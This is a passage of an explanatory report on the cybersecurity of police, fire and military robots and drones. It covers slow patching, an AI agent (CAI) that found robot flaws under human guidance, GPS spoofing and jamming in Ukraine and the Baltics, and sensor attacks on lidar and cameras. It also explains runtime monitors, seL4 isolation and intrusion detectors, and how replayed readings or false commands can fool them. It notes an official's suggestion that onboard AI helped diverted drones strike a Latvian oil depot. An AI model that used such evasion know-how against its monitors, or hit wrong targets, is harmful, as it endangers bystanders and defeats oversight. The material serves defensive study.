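Safety testing takes longer still. An update that fixes a security flaw in a robot's Wi-Fi software may also contain new walking software. The robot may then need more room to stop or place its feet differently on stairs, so the department should repeat its stopping and stair tests before a crew works beside it. Makers can reduce this work by releasing security fixes separately from new features. A change confined to the Wi-Fi software needs fewer tests if the maker can show that it does not affect movement.

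Sometimes no update exists because the maker has not responded to a reported flaw. Four of the six vendors that IOActive contacted in 2017 replied. Two said they would fix the flaws but never did, and one flaw was fixed more than a year later. Unitree stopped answering Makris and Finisterre about the Bluetooth flaw in July 2025. Mayoral-Vilches, citing an earlier review, says robot flaws stay open for several years on average. "What compromise has done and could do to people, infrastructure and missions" gives database figures on fixes, and "Should buyers judge a robot by its maker or by tests?" covers legal duties to provide fixes.

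An owner who refuses updates from a maker they distrust keeps every flaw that those updates would repair. Posch (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, describes a video by Benn Jordan, who found suspicious traffic from a Unitree robot dog to Chinese servers. Posch lists general distrust of the firmware updates among the reasons not to use these robots. The account is second-hand and relies on one person's tests.

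Makris told IEEE Spectrum that malicious software planted through the Bluetooth flaw could also secretly stop a robot from installing new firmware. A department that suspects a break-in therefore can't rely on the version number the robot shows, and may have to ask the maker to reinstall everything.

### Faster discovery and machines that last for years

The team found the 38 flaws with help from CAI, an AI agent that Alias Robotics develops. They gave CAI each robot's name and access to it, but no technical documents. CAI looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and built working demonstrations where it could. Human operators guided it throughout and stepped in when a test reached the makers' cloud servers. The team rated the severity of the flaws itself. Two of the exoskeleton flaws were found by reading the app's code and had no working demonstration.

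CAI took about 7 hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts, though neither figure is a controlled measurement. According to the paper's abstract, such flaws would once have taken months to find. That is hard to reconcile with the 33-hour estimate, or with the study's one direct comparison, in which an outside team led by people got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours. Even allowing for Alias Robotics' commercial interest, the study is good evidence that someone without years of robotics experience can now do much of this work with an AI agent, and models have improved since the paper appeared in March 2026.

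A simple calculation shows what this means for a fleet. The average number of open flaws in a robot equals the number disclosed per year multiplied by the average time, in years, that each stays open. Suppose researchers disclose four flaws a year, the maker fixes each one immediately, and a department installs updates every 90 days. Each flaw then stays open for 45 days on average:

4 × 45/365 ≈ 0.5.

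If AI raises disclosures to 20 a year, the average rises to about 2.5 open flaws. To get back to 0.5, the department would have to cut the average delay from 45 days to 9, which leaves little time for safety tests. These numbers are invented, but the relationship holds for any fleet.

A robot becomes more exposed once its maker ends support. At four flaws a year, a robot that stays in service for five more years would accumulate 20 unfixed flaws. A department might plan to keep a $100,000 robot that long, so the purchase contract should state the support period.

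Makers can use the same agents to test a robot before they sell it, which could in time leave fewer flaws for others to find. But the results will not help owners who never receive them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported the 38 flaws to the makers but did not request CVE numbers, because they think the system does little to get products repaired. As a result, a department that watches only the CVE catalog will not learn about any of these flaws.

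Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also want defensive AI agents that write, check and install repairs in real time. These agents could fix flaws on an office server as soon as they are found, but on a robot that works next to people, they would replace the software faster than anyone could test how the robot moves with it. Automatic repairs are easier to justify for parts that cannot affect movement, such as a video service or a stored password.

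### Signatures that may need replacing

All of this assumes that nobody can forge an update's signature. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It describes no immediate threat to the public and says the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement names no algorithms, so robot owners cannot tell from it whether the weaknesses affect their update signatures.

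If an attacker could forge a maker's signature without stealing its private key, the robot would accept a malicious update as genuine. The update would also pass the secure start-up check every time the robot was switched on.

The maker can prevent this by sending an update that lets the robot check a new kind of signature, but it must do so while the old kind is still secure. Once others can forge the old signature, the robot cannot tell the maker's update from an attacker's. A spare robot kept in storage during those years could miss the change and need a technician to update it by hand.

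Some robots cannot switch to post-quantum signatures at all, because their makers fixed the signature-checking method in permanent memory. These signatures are also much longer than the usual ones, which can be a problem for a motor controller with little storage. Makers of new robots can prepare by requiring two signatures that use different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. Buyers can ask which of a robot's computers can switch to a new signature method after the sale, because a drone with a modern main processor may still have a battery or motor controller that cannot.

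## Does autonomy protect a robot from jamming and false signals?

Autonomy protects a robot from jamming of its radio link, because the robot can operate without the link. It does not protect against false signals, and it can make their effects worse if nobody is watching closely enough to notice a mistake. In 2026, Ukrainian long-range drones strayed into three NATO countries, and Ukrainian and Baltic officials blamed Russian interference.

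### The case for working without a link

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, considers communication the hardest problem with ground robots. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*, he explains that a robot that loses its link either stops or goes out of control. Hills, tree lines and buildings can block the signal even without jamming, and forest can also block a satellite link. A Latvian soldier quoted in Developments Today's *Autonomy still depends on connectivity* said dense foliage quickly weakens the connection to the Natrix, a Latvian ground robot.

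A lost link can put a person in danger even when the robot does nothing harmful. Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb disposal technician, used a Talon robot daily in Afghanistan in 2013. Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, he recalls that his team's missions failed most often because the robot lost contact behind buildings and in ditches. The team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

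Autonomy also gives jammers less time to disrupt a drone. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) cites a trainer in a Ukrainian drone unit who said that jammers cannot run day and night because both sides are short of power and people. Crews usually identify who is flying before they switch a jammer on, so a pilot who hits the target on the first pass may avoid being jammed. A drone that can steer itself through the last part of the flight may no longer need its link to the pilot by the time jamming starts.

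### What happened when satellite links failed

Many Ukrainian robots avoid ordinary radio jamming by using Starlink, the satellite internet service of the US company SpaceX. The service has failed or changed several times since 2025, so there is some evidence of what robots do without it.

In July 2025, an internal software failure took Starlink down in many countries. Ukrainian units lost it along the whole front for about two and a half hours, Reuters reported. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that crews flew combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. The failure had much the same effect as successful jamming. Another outage hit the front that September, according to Army Recognition's *Starlink disruption exposes limits of Ukrainian battlefield reliance on U.S. private company* (2025).

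Russian units lost Starlink service in February 2026, when SpaceX blocked terminals not registered in Ukraine. At least nine Russian military bloggers reported lost connections, according to AFP's *Pro-War Bloggers Report Starlink Outage on Ukrainian Front Line* (2026). OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, an analysis from a Polish research institute, reports that within days Russia was sending terminals for other satellites to the front and making more use of mesh networks, in which each device passes on signals for the others.

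Russia's ground robots seem to have taken longer to recover from the loss of Starlink. In March, a Ukrainian commander said soldiers were walking beside many of them, which suggested that operators had to steer from close by. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink* noted that this defeats much of the purpose of a robot. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the commander was describing an enemy's equipment.

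#### The speed limit of autumn 2026

On the night of October 14, 2026, Ukraine's drones began losing their connection to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, whenever they flew too fast. The cutoff speed varied between 72 and 161 kilometers per hour, according to *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* (Stanciuc, 2026). One army corps reported that at 110 to 120 kilometers per hour the link dropped for 10 to 20 seconds. A drone at those speeds travels 300 to 670 meters during that time with nobody in control.

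NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption* reports that a commander told The New York Times that troops lost drones worth more than $1 million when the video feeds stopped on the way to Russian targets. Starshield's speed limit also affected the interceptors that protect Ukrainian cities. An interceptor loses contact with its operator above 161 kilometers per hour, while Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at about 400 kilometers per hour. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky blamed the limit for successful Russian strikes on electrical substations.

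Nobody has accepted responsibility. SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk said the US government decides on any Starshield limits. Reuters, citing two US officials, traced the order to the White House, but President Donald Trump denied giving it. According to Zelensky, SpaceX denied any restrictions and blamed a technical problem. Ukraine drove Starshield terminals into other European countries, where Zelensky said they worked normally at speed. If so, the cause was probably a location-based rule rather than faulty terminals, although a software error could have applied the rule by mistake.

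SpaceX had introduced speed limits in early 2026 to stop Russian crews from using Starlink on attack drones. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield. Kirill Lyukov, who works on drones at a Ukrainian charity, says in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) that the limit for ordinary terminals averaged just over 70 kilometers per hour. At least three units lost their links at about 75 kilometers per hour that October night, so the simplest explanation is that Ukraine's exemption had stopped working and the limit was being applied to its drones too.

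It is also unclear whether or when the limit ended. Ukraine's defense ministry said it had ended, according to *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026), published on October 24. But Zelensky reported new throttling on November 12, and two soldiers told Cook that month that the limits were still in place. On November 24, Zelensky again said that SpaceX was restricting the service, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*.

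These events are a strong argument for autonomy. An interceptor that could follow its target by camera would not need a link while flying at 400 kilometers per hour. But it would have to tell a Russian drone from a Ukrainian one, or from a small airplane, without a person checking.

### How a false satellite signal moves a drone

A drone that flies without a link still has to know where it is, and most use satellite navigation. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and converts that into a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, so the measured distance to satellite *i* is

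*ρᵢ* = |*x* − *sᵢ*| + *cb*,

where *x* is the drone's position, *sᵢ* is the satellite's position, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the clock error. The receiver has to find three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs at least four satellites.

Spoofing replaces the real signals with stronger false ones. Light travels about 300 meters in a microsecond, so a false signal that seems one microsecond late adds about 300 meters to one of the distances the receiver measures. The receiver then calculates a position that fits the false distances. The position changes only if the delays differ between signals, because the receiver treats a delay shared by all of them as an error in its own clock and corrects it.

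The drone moves in the opposite direction to the false position. Suppose a drone is flying north and its false position drifts east at 5 meters per second. The autopilot steers west to correct the apparent error. After an hour, the drone is 18 kilometers west of its route, but its software has recorded it as on course.

Jamming can have a similar result. A drone with no satellite signal has to estimate its position from its speed, heading and time in the air. If it can't measure the wind, a steady crosswind of 5 meters per second would also push it 18 kilometers off course in an hour. Where a drone comes down therefore doesn't show whether it was jammed or received false signals.

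### The Baltic diversions

Several stray Ukrainian drones hit Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in late March 2026, according to Chronicle.lu (2026). The most serious incident in Latvia came early on May 7, when two drones crossed the border from Russia and crashed. One hit an oil depot in Rēzekne, about 40 kilometers inside the country, and damaged four empty tanks. Firefighters put out a smoldering area of about 30 square meters, and the town closed its schools for the day.

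Latvia's first official statement, the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace*, said the armed forces could not yet confirm the drones' origin. The ministry still held Russia responsible because Russian electronic warfare can change the path of Ukrainian drones. Russia accused Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to attack St. Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). Three days later, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and said Russia had deliberately diverted them, the Kyiv Post reported. Latvia's prime minister replaced the defense minister amid calls for his resignation.

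On May 19, a Romanian F-16 on a NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. It was the first time an allied jet had destroyed a drone that officials believed was Ukrainian, according to *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026). The next day, another drone sent people in Lithuania's capital, Vilnius, into shelters and closed the airport.

Lithuania then published evidence of 36 spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, up from three at the start of 2025. Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, told Reuters that the transmitters could falsify signals up to 450 kilometers away (*Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says*, 2026). Russia denies interfering with signals in Europe.

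The 450-kilometer figure probably doesn't apply to low-flying drones. Satellite navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks those from a distant transmitter. The distance to the radio horizon in kilometers is about 4.1 times the square root of the height in meters. A transmitter on a 50-meter mast could reach a drone flying at 500 meters from about 120 kilometers away. To receive its signal at 450 kilometers, an aircraft would have to fly at about 10,000 meters, where airliners cruise. Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometers from Kaliningrad. If the drones that came down there were flying low, the interference probably came from somewhere nearer, such as the part of Russia they had just crossed.

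Onboard AI may also have contributed. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' center for unmanned systems, noted that the drones that hit the depot had the same point of impact. In European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026), he suggests that their programming may have included AI. A drone trained to recognize oil tanks by camera could also recognize them in Latvia. Early accounts do not fully support his suggestion, because the ministry found debris at the depot on May 7 but was still looking for the second crash site. If Kairišs is right, false navigation brought the drones to Latvia and their autonomy helped them hit something there.

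Livingstone distinguishes these cases from a May 29 incident in Galați, Romania, in which a drone hit an apartment block and wounded two people. Russia had launched that drone itself rather than diverting a Ukrainian one.

Ukraine's defenses can have the same effect on Russian drones. In September, NATO jets shot down a Russian Gerbera drone carrying explosives over Lithuania. Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) reports that Lithuanian President Gitanas Nausėda said preliminary information indicated that Ukrainian electronic warfare had diverted it on its way to Ukraine. Any country that uses electronic warfare against drones may send armed ones toward people who have no part in the war, even unintentionally.

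None of these governments has published a drone's flight records, which could show whether its satellite position jumped, drifted or disappeared. Ukraine and the Baltic states also have reasons to blame Russia. Their explanation is still the most likely, because Ukraine gained nothing from hitting an empty oil depot in a friendly country.

### False readings from cameras and lidar

Robots inside buildings rarely receive satellite signals, so they navigate with cameras and lidar. Authentication can't protect these sensors from false signals, because light carries no proof of its source.

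Most of the measured attacks concern self-driving cars. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used false laser echoes to try to make a car's software detect an obstacle that was not there. Their best method succeeded about 75 percent of the time. A false obstacle makes a vehicle brake, and it could trap a rescue robot in a corridor.

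Hiding a real obstacle is more dangerous. In *You Can't See Me* (2023), Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues used a laser to make a lidar system discard its measurements of an object. In tests with a moving vehicle, they removed 90 percent of the object's data points in 92.7 percent of attempts. The software could then fail to detect an obstacle directly in front of the vehicle.

Cameras have a similar weakness, even when the attacker doesn't use readable instructions like those covered in "Can a robot's AI be turned against its operator without breaking in?" In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier mistook it for a different sign in 84.8 percent of the video frames taken from a moving car. The classifier was small by today's standards, so a current model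 might do better.

These results do not apply directly to a police or fire robot. It moves more slowly than a car, so it has more time to take another measurement, and an attacker would need a clear view of its sensors. But smoke and dust can produce false echoes or hide a person even without an attacker.

#### Why legs leave less time

A legged robot has to keep correcting its balance, so it can fail sooner than other machines when its sensor data is corrupted. Sabouri estimates that a legged robot can lose its balance within 50 milliseconds of receiving corrupted data, while a drone has 50 to 500 milliseconds and a wheeled robot more than 500.

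| | Four-legged robot | Drone | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before bad sensor data destabilizes it | Under 50 ms | 50–500 ms | Over 500 ms |
| Longest acceptable delay in the control loop | 10 ms | 100 ms | 500 ms |
| Recovery after a failure | Several steps to regain balance | Usually impossible after a crash | Stops where it is |

The figures are broad categories, not measurements of particular robots. Sabouri classed only 15 of the survey's sources as direct evidence from four-legged robots, and much of the rest came from work on cars, drones and other machines.

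The effect of a false signal also depends on which sensor it targets. A legged robot balances mainly with motion sensors inside its body and joints, which an outsider cannot reach with a laser. It uses cameras and lidar to choose where to step. Many legged robots can cross a flat floor without seeing it, so a false image may do little harm there. On stairs or rubble, the same image could make the robot step where there is nothing to stand on.

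### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to protect a radio link is to add a backup. The trainer cited by Gosselin-Malo described drones with two or three receivers on different frequencies, so that a pilot who loses one can switch to another. This works less well against the many Russian jamming systems that now cover almost the whole frequency range.

Fiber-optic control does not use radio, so radio jamming has no effect on it. The robot unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, which carries commands and video as light. The operator can also steer using the camera, without satellite navigation. But the cable limits the robot's range. It can snag or break on sharp edges in rubble, and fire can destroy it. Fiber-optic control therefore suits a bomb disposal robot in an open street better than a robot searching several floors. A hose robot already drags a line behind it, so running a protected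 cable along the hose would add little to the crew's work.

Visual navigation uses a camera instead of satellite signals. Some systems compare the ground below with stored maps, while others measure how the scene moves from one image to the next and add up the distance. With the second method, errors also accumulate. If the error is 1 percent of the distance traveled, a robot is off by 1 meter after 100 meters of corridor, and a drone is off by 3 kilometers after 300 kilometers. Comparing images with a map corrects this, as long as the camera has a clear view and the place still matches the map. Thick smoke blocks most of the view, and a collapsed building no longer matches its floor plan.

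Cross-checking compares sensors that are hard for an attacker to deceive at the same time. A drone can compare its satellite position with the movement that its accelerometers measure. A small constant error *e* in an accelerometer produces a position error of ½*et*² after time *t*. With an error of 0.01 meters per second squared, that is 18 meters after one minute. If the satellite position jumps 300 meters away from the accelerometer estimate in that minute, it is clearly wrong. After an hour, the accelerometer's own error could reach 65 kilometers, so this check alone might miss a gradual shift. Better accelerometers reduce the error, but their higher price is harder to justify on a drone that its owner expects to lose.

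A robot can also draw the wrong conclusion when its sensors disagree. In smoke, its camera and lidar may both fail to detect a person whom a thermal camera shows clearly. Software that follows the majority would then reject the correct reading. The software needs to account for when each sensor is unreliable, and even then a successful check only shows that something is wrong. "Can a separate safety system contain a compromised robot?" covers what the robot should do next.

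Authenticated satellite signals counter spoofing more directly. Since 2025, the European Union's Galileo system has let suitable receivers check that navigation data came from Galileo, much as a robot checks a signed update. This stops attackers from inventing the data, but they could still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late. Military signals are encrypted, which makes them harder to imitate. But an army that uses another country's signals depends on that country for the keys, much as Ukraine depends on the United States for Starshield.

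Authenticating satellite signals does not prevent jamming. A drone that rejects every false signal may still have no satellite position, and then it has to rely on its camera and accelerometers. A search robot under a concrete roof normally has no satellite position, so a fire department would gain more from sensors that work in smoke than from authentication.

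## Can a separate safety system contain a compromised robot?

A separate safety system can contain a compromised robot if the intruder cannot reach the system and its designers chose the right safety response. In the strongest test so far, professional hackers with full control of one part of a helicopter's computer could not affect its flight. Separate safety systems protect less well against harmful orders that look genuine, and an attacker can sometimes trigger the safety response to disable a robot.

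### Emergency stops

A hard-wired emergency stop is a button that opens an electrical circuit. This cuts power to the motors whatever the software is doing, so even an intruder who has replaced every program on the robot can't prevent it. A networked stop is a message sent from the operator control unit over a radio link to the robot's main computer, and it fails if an intruder controls any of these. The stop command that researchers found exposed on the Vision 60 was a networked stop.

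A stop button on the robot's body only helps someone standing next to it, who during a siege may be the gunman. A small separate transmitter can let the operator stop the robot from a distance if its receiver on the robot connects directly to the power circuit. If the receiver cuts the power whenever it loses the signal, a jammer can stop the robot, but if it cuts the power only after receiving a stop message, a jammer can keep the operator from stopping the robot. The receiver cannot reliably distinguish jamming from a thick wall blocking the signal, so the designers have to choose which failure they prefer. Cutting the power when the signal is lost is usually better for a heavy robot near the public, but not for a vehicle carrying a wounded soldier.

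Cutting the power also makes a legged robot collapse, possibly onto a crew below it on the stairs. A two-step stop reduces this danger. The circuit first signals the robot to sit down, then cuts the power a second later, even if a compromised computer has kept the robot standing.

### Speed limits and runtime monitors

A separate motor controller can limit speed and force all the time, without anyone pressing a button. For robots that work beside people, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate, as Feng and colleagues note. Designers can calculate a speed limit from those figures.

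The limit is useful only if the main computer cannot change it. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample from PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. PX4 limits how fast a drone can tilt forward or back, but anyone who controls the ground station can raise that limit during flight.

A fixed limit slows the robot even when there is no danger, whereas a runtime monitor can be more flexible. Many monitors follow a design called Simplex, which engineers first developed to test new controllers and install updates safely on running machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a capable but not fully trusted controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

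The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a robot moves toward a wall at 3 meters per second and can brake at 3 meters per second squared. It needs 1.5 meters to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.3 meters before the next check, so the monitor must take over while the wall is at least 1.8 meters away. For a real robot, engineers make the same calculation for tilt, turning and balance to find the set of conditions from which the safe controller can always recover.

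*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. For example, an AI model might find a route through a smoky building, while the safe controller that replaces it can only brake and keep the robot upright.

If engineers calculate the safe conditions too cautiously, the monitor interrupts the robot more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reduces this problem by preparing several safe controllers and choosing among them as the situation changes. The design kept a path-following robot safe despite faults that the researchers introduced in simulation and on physical hardware. It also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitating examples. An intruder is harder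 to guard against than a fault, because the intruder may know the safety limits and falsify the readings that the monitor relies on.

A monitor can also fail because its designers misjudged how the robot moves. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026), a safety guard braked simulated drones as if they could stop instantly. The drones overshot by 6 to 8 centimeters in narrow passages, and eight drones crashed across 6 of the 60 missions.

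*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most monitors protect the vehicle rather than its mission. A compromised search robot could waste its battery in an empty corridor without breaking any speed or distance limit. The framework therefore also checks whether the vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints after a command. RoboGuard checks a language model's plan before the robot acts, so it can't catch an intruder who writes directly to the motor controllers.

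### Isolating programs from each other

A monitor is no use if an intruder can switch it off. To protect it, engineers can put the monitor on its own circuit board or use a verified operating system to isolate it from other programs on a shared computer.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. Each program has a set of permissions, such as using one area of memory or sending messages to one other program. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by seL4's developers, describes their proofs that no program can gain more permissions than the system's design allows or change data that its permissions don't cover. Both limits hold even if the program is full of flaws or under an intruder's control.

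*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code and its proof about 480,000. Writing the code took two person-years, and proving it correct took 11 more. Robot makers can reuse the verified microkernel without repeating that work.

#### The HACMS tests

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which ended in 2017. The program used ground vehicles, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. A team of professional hackers attacked them before and after other researchers rebuilt the vehicles' software.

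| Vehicles | What the attack team had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| All original vehicles | Six weeks with the vehicles, documents and source code | The team found serious flaws in every vehicle and took over the quadcopter in flight |
| Rebuilt quadcopter, first phase | Six weeks with the documents and source code, but no physical attacks | The team could not break in |
| Rebuilt quadcopter and Little Bird, second phase | The same knowledge, plus administrator rights in the section running the camera software | The team destroyed the quadcopter's vision program but could not affect its flight |
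| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick | The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight |

DARPA was confident enough to run the flight test with two test pilots aboard. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

Isolation protects flight better than it protects the mission. The Little Bird's camera can guide it around a target. In an earlier attack, a virus made the camera fold away, and the crew would have had to abort, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). The redesign put the camera software in its own section, where a virus elsewhere can't reach it. But an intruder inside that section can still switch off the camera or send false data. Isolating an AI model that interprets images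 would have the same limitation. It could keep an intruder in the model away from the motors, but the robot would still have to decide whether to trust the model's report that a corridor is clear.

#### What the proofs left out

DARPA says nobody has hacked the system to this day. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the attack team's final report, describes the rebuilt vehicles as having an unprecedented level of security against many kinds of attack, but it also lists weaknesses that remained at the end. The team got an aircraft to cross its geofence, a virtual boundary it was supposed to stay inside. It also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the designers had misjudged how quickly the vehicle could slow down. The two accounts are compatible if DARPA means only that nobody has broken out of an isolated section.

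Draper traced both failures to the specifications. If a specification assumes better brakes than the vehicle has, the vehicle can hit a wall even though its software is provably correct.

The program also assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not touch it, although its final demonstrations did include malware loaded by a maintenance worker. Ruling out physical access is reasonable for a helicopter in flight, but less so for a police robot within a suspect's reach. The program left out jamming and many other aspects of communications security. The seL4 developers add that they still relied on an informal argument to link their proofs to the security of a whole vehicle.

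HACMS researchers also studied how to apply the tools to small military ground robots, and DARPA later used them on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. A police or fire department would still have to ask whether the robot it is buying isolates its programs.

### Harmful orders that pass every check

An intruder who controls the ground station can send commands that are correctly formatted and authenticated but dangerous. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a command to open a drone's parachute while it is climbing. The autopilot's documentation rules this out, but earlier researchers had found that the software did not enforce it. HACMS-style isolation would let the command through because it comes from the expected source and is correctly formatted.

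Amorim and colleagues therefore combined seL4 with a runtime monitor called DATUM, which checks each command against rules about values, order and timing. DATUM blocks the parachute command, while seL4 prevents an intruder in the drone's network software from bypassing the monitor. In simulation, DATUM caught all three harmful command sequences that the researchers tried, but they had written rules for those same three. The test therefore shows that DATUM can enforce known rules, but not how many dangerous commands the rules miss.

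The protection added little delay. With PX4, isolation raised the average message delay from 1.0 to 6.7 milliseconds, and adding the monitor raised it to 6.9. A drone flying at 15 meters per second travels about 9 centimeters in the extra 5.9 milliseconds.

The rules can also block a sensible order, such as when a skilled pilot might open the parachute early to slow the drone before a head-on crash. Amorim and colleagues accept this drawback because the rules also limit the harm from an unskilled pilot's mistakes, and engineers can adjust them to suit a crew's experience. But if the ground station can switch the rules off, an intruder there can too.

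### Detecting an attack from the robot's movements

A robot under attack may move strangely before its network software reports a problem. In 2014, Vuong, Filippoupolitis and colleagues, in *Physical Indicators of Cyber Attacks Against a Rescue Robot*, flooded a small four-wheeled robot with network traffic. They ran it on a stand, with a wired network connection and a steady power supply, so that friction, a weak signal or a fading battery could not explain the results. In one test, the wheels stopped four times although the speed setting was constant. In another, a command to speed up took effect 2.5 seconds late.

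The researchers also ran Snort, a common program for detecting network attacks. During a light flood of traffic, the wheels faltered, but Snort gave no alert until the traffic increased. Users set Snort's alert threshold, so a lower one might have caught the light flood, probably with more false alarms.

The 2014 experiment produced no detection rates, but a follow-up on the same kind of robot did. Vuong, Loukas and Gan (2015), in *Performance evaluation of cyber-physical intrusion detection on a robotic vehicle*, trained a detector on four computer readings, such as network traffic, and four physical ones, such as wheel speed and vibration. The table gives its results on data not used in training. The last three columns are for the detector that used all eight readings.

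| Attack | Accuracy, computer readings only | Accuracy, all readings | False alarms | Missed attacks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding the network | 90.5% | 66.7% | 10.8% | 41.4% | 1.0 s |
| Sending rogue commands | 72.8% | 82.0% | 29.6% | 5.7% | 1.0–1.5 s |
| Malware that slows the network | 79.7% | 80.9% | 25.7% | 11.3% | 1.0–2.0 s |
| Malware that overloads the processor | 85.3% | 85.2% | 5.4% | 26.2% | 1.0–1.2 s |

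Physical readings helped the detector most against rogue commands, which made the robot jitter, but made it much worse at recognizing a flood attack. False alarms are the bigger practical problem. When there was no attack, the detector reported one 5 to 30 percent of the time. A robot that stopped for every alarm would stand still for about 3 to 18 seconds of each minute, even with no attacker. The detector is therefore better suited to slowing the robot and warning the operator than to stopping the robot.

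Collecting and processing the readings accounted for about one second of the delay. Most readings arrived only once a second, so newer equipment could probably respond faster. It is less clear how well the detector would work on a rough floor or against an attack it had not been trained on.

A Norwegian thesis, *Using machine learning to detect cyber and physical attacks in mobile robots*, tried a similar approach on a Boston Dynamics Spot, which is much closer to the robots police use. It tested two physical and two cyber attacks and described the results as promising.

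An intruder may also hide the signs of an attack. According to *ViSTR-GP* (2025), a study of industrial robots, detectors that compare a robot's actual and expected movements often give false alarms, and attackers can fool them by replaying old, genuine readings. The study's method monitors the robot with an overhead camera, which an intruder in the robot does not automatically control. A police team could get a similar independent view from a drone.

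### How far a robot travels before it stops

The distance a robot covers before it stops has two parts. It travels at full speed until something detects the attack, and then it brakes. For speed *v*, detection time *t* and braking rate *a*, the total is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

The table compares the 50-kilogram robot described earlier, which carries 225 joules at 3 meters per second, with the same robot limited to 1 meter per second. The assumed braking rate is 3 meters per second squared in both cases.

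| Time to detect the attack | Distance at 3 m/s | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.1 m | 0.4 m |
| 1.0 s | 4.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 2.0 s | 7.5 m | 2.2 m |

With the delays measured in 2015, the faster robot would travel 4.5 to 7.5 meters, which is longer than many rooms. Limiting it to 1 meter per second shortens the distance about as much as detecting the attack ten times faster, and a speed limit causes no false alarms. But the robot then takes a minute to cross a 60-meter corridor instead of 20 seconds.

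Braking may also be worse than the designers assumed. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the faster robot needs 3 meters to brake instead of 1.5. The HACMS ground vehicle had the same kind of problem.

### When stopping is the wrong response

All of this assumes that a stopped robot is safe, which is not always true. A robot that stops in a stairwell can block a fire crew's way out, and a drone over a crowd cannot just stop, because it has to land before its battery runs out. The hose robot that shuts off its water and the vehicle that halts under fire, both mentioned earlier, pose the same problem.

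The main alternatives are returning to base, holding position and handing control back to a person. An attacker can provoke or exploit each of them.

| Response | When it works | When it is dangerous | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A wheeled robot is in an empty corridor | The robot blocks an exit or is under fire | Jam or flood the link, or create a false obstacle |
| Return | A drone has a clear route home | A crew still needs the robot, or the route crosses a fire | Jam the link to end the mission, or falsify the robot's position |
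| Hold | The link fails briefly | The battery runs low, or the place becomes dangerous | Keep jamming until the battery runs out |
| Hand back control | The operator has a working link and a clear view | The operator is busy or does not understand the situation | Cause repeated false alarms, or take over the control unit |

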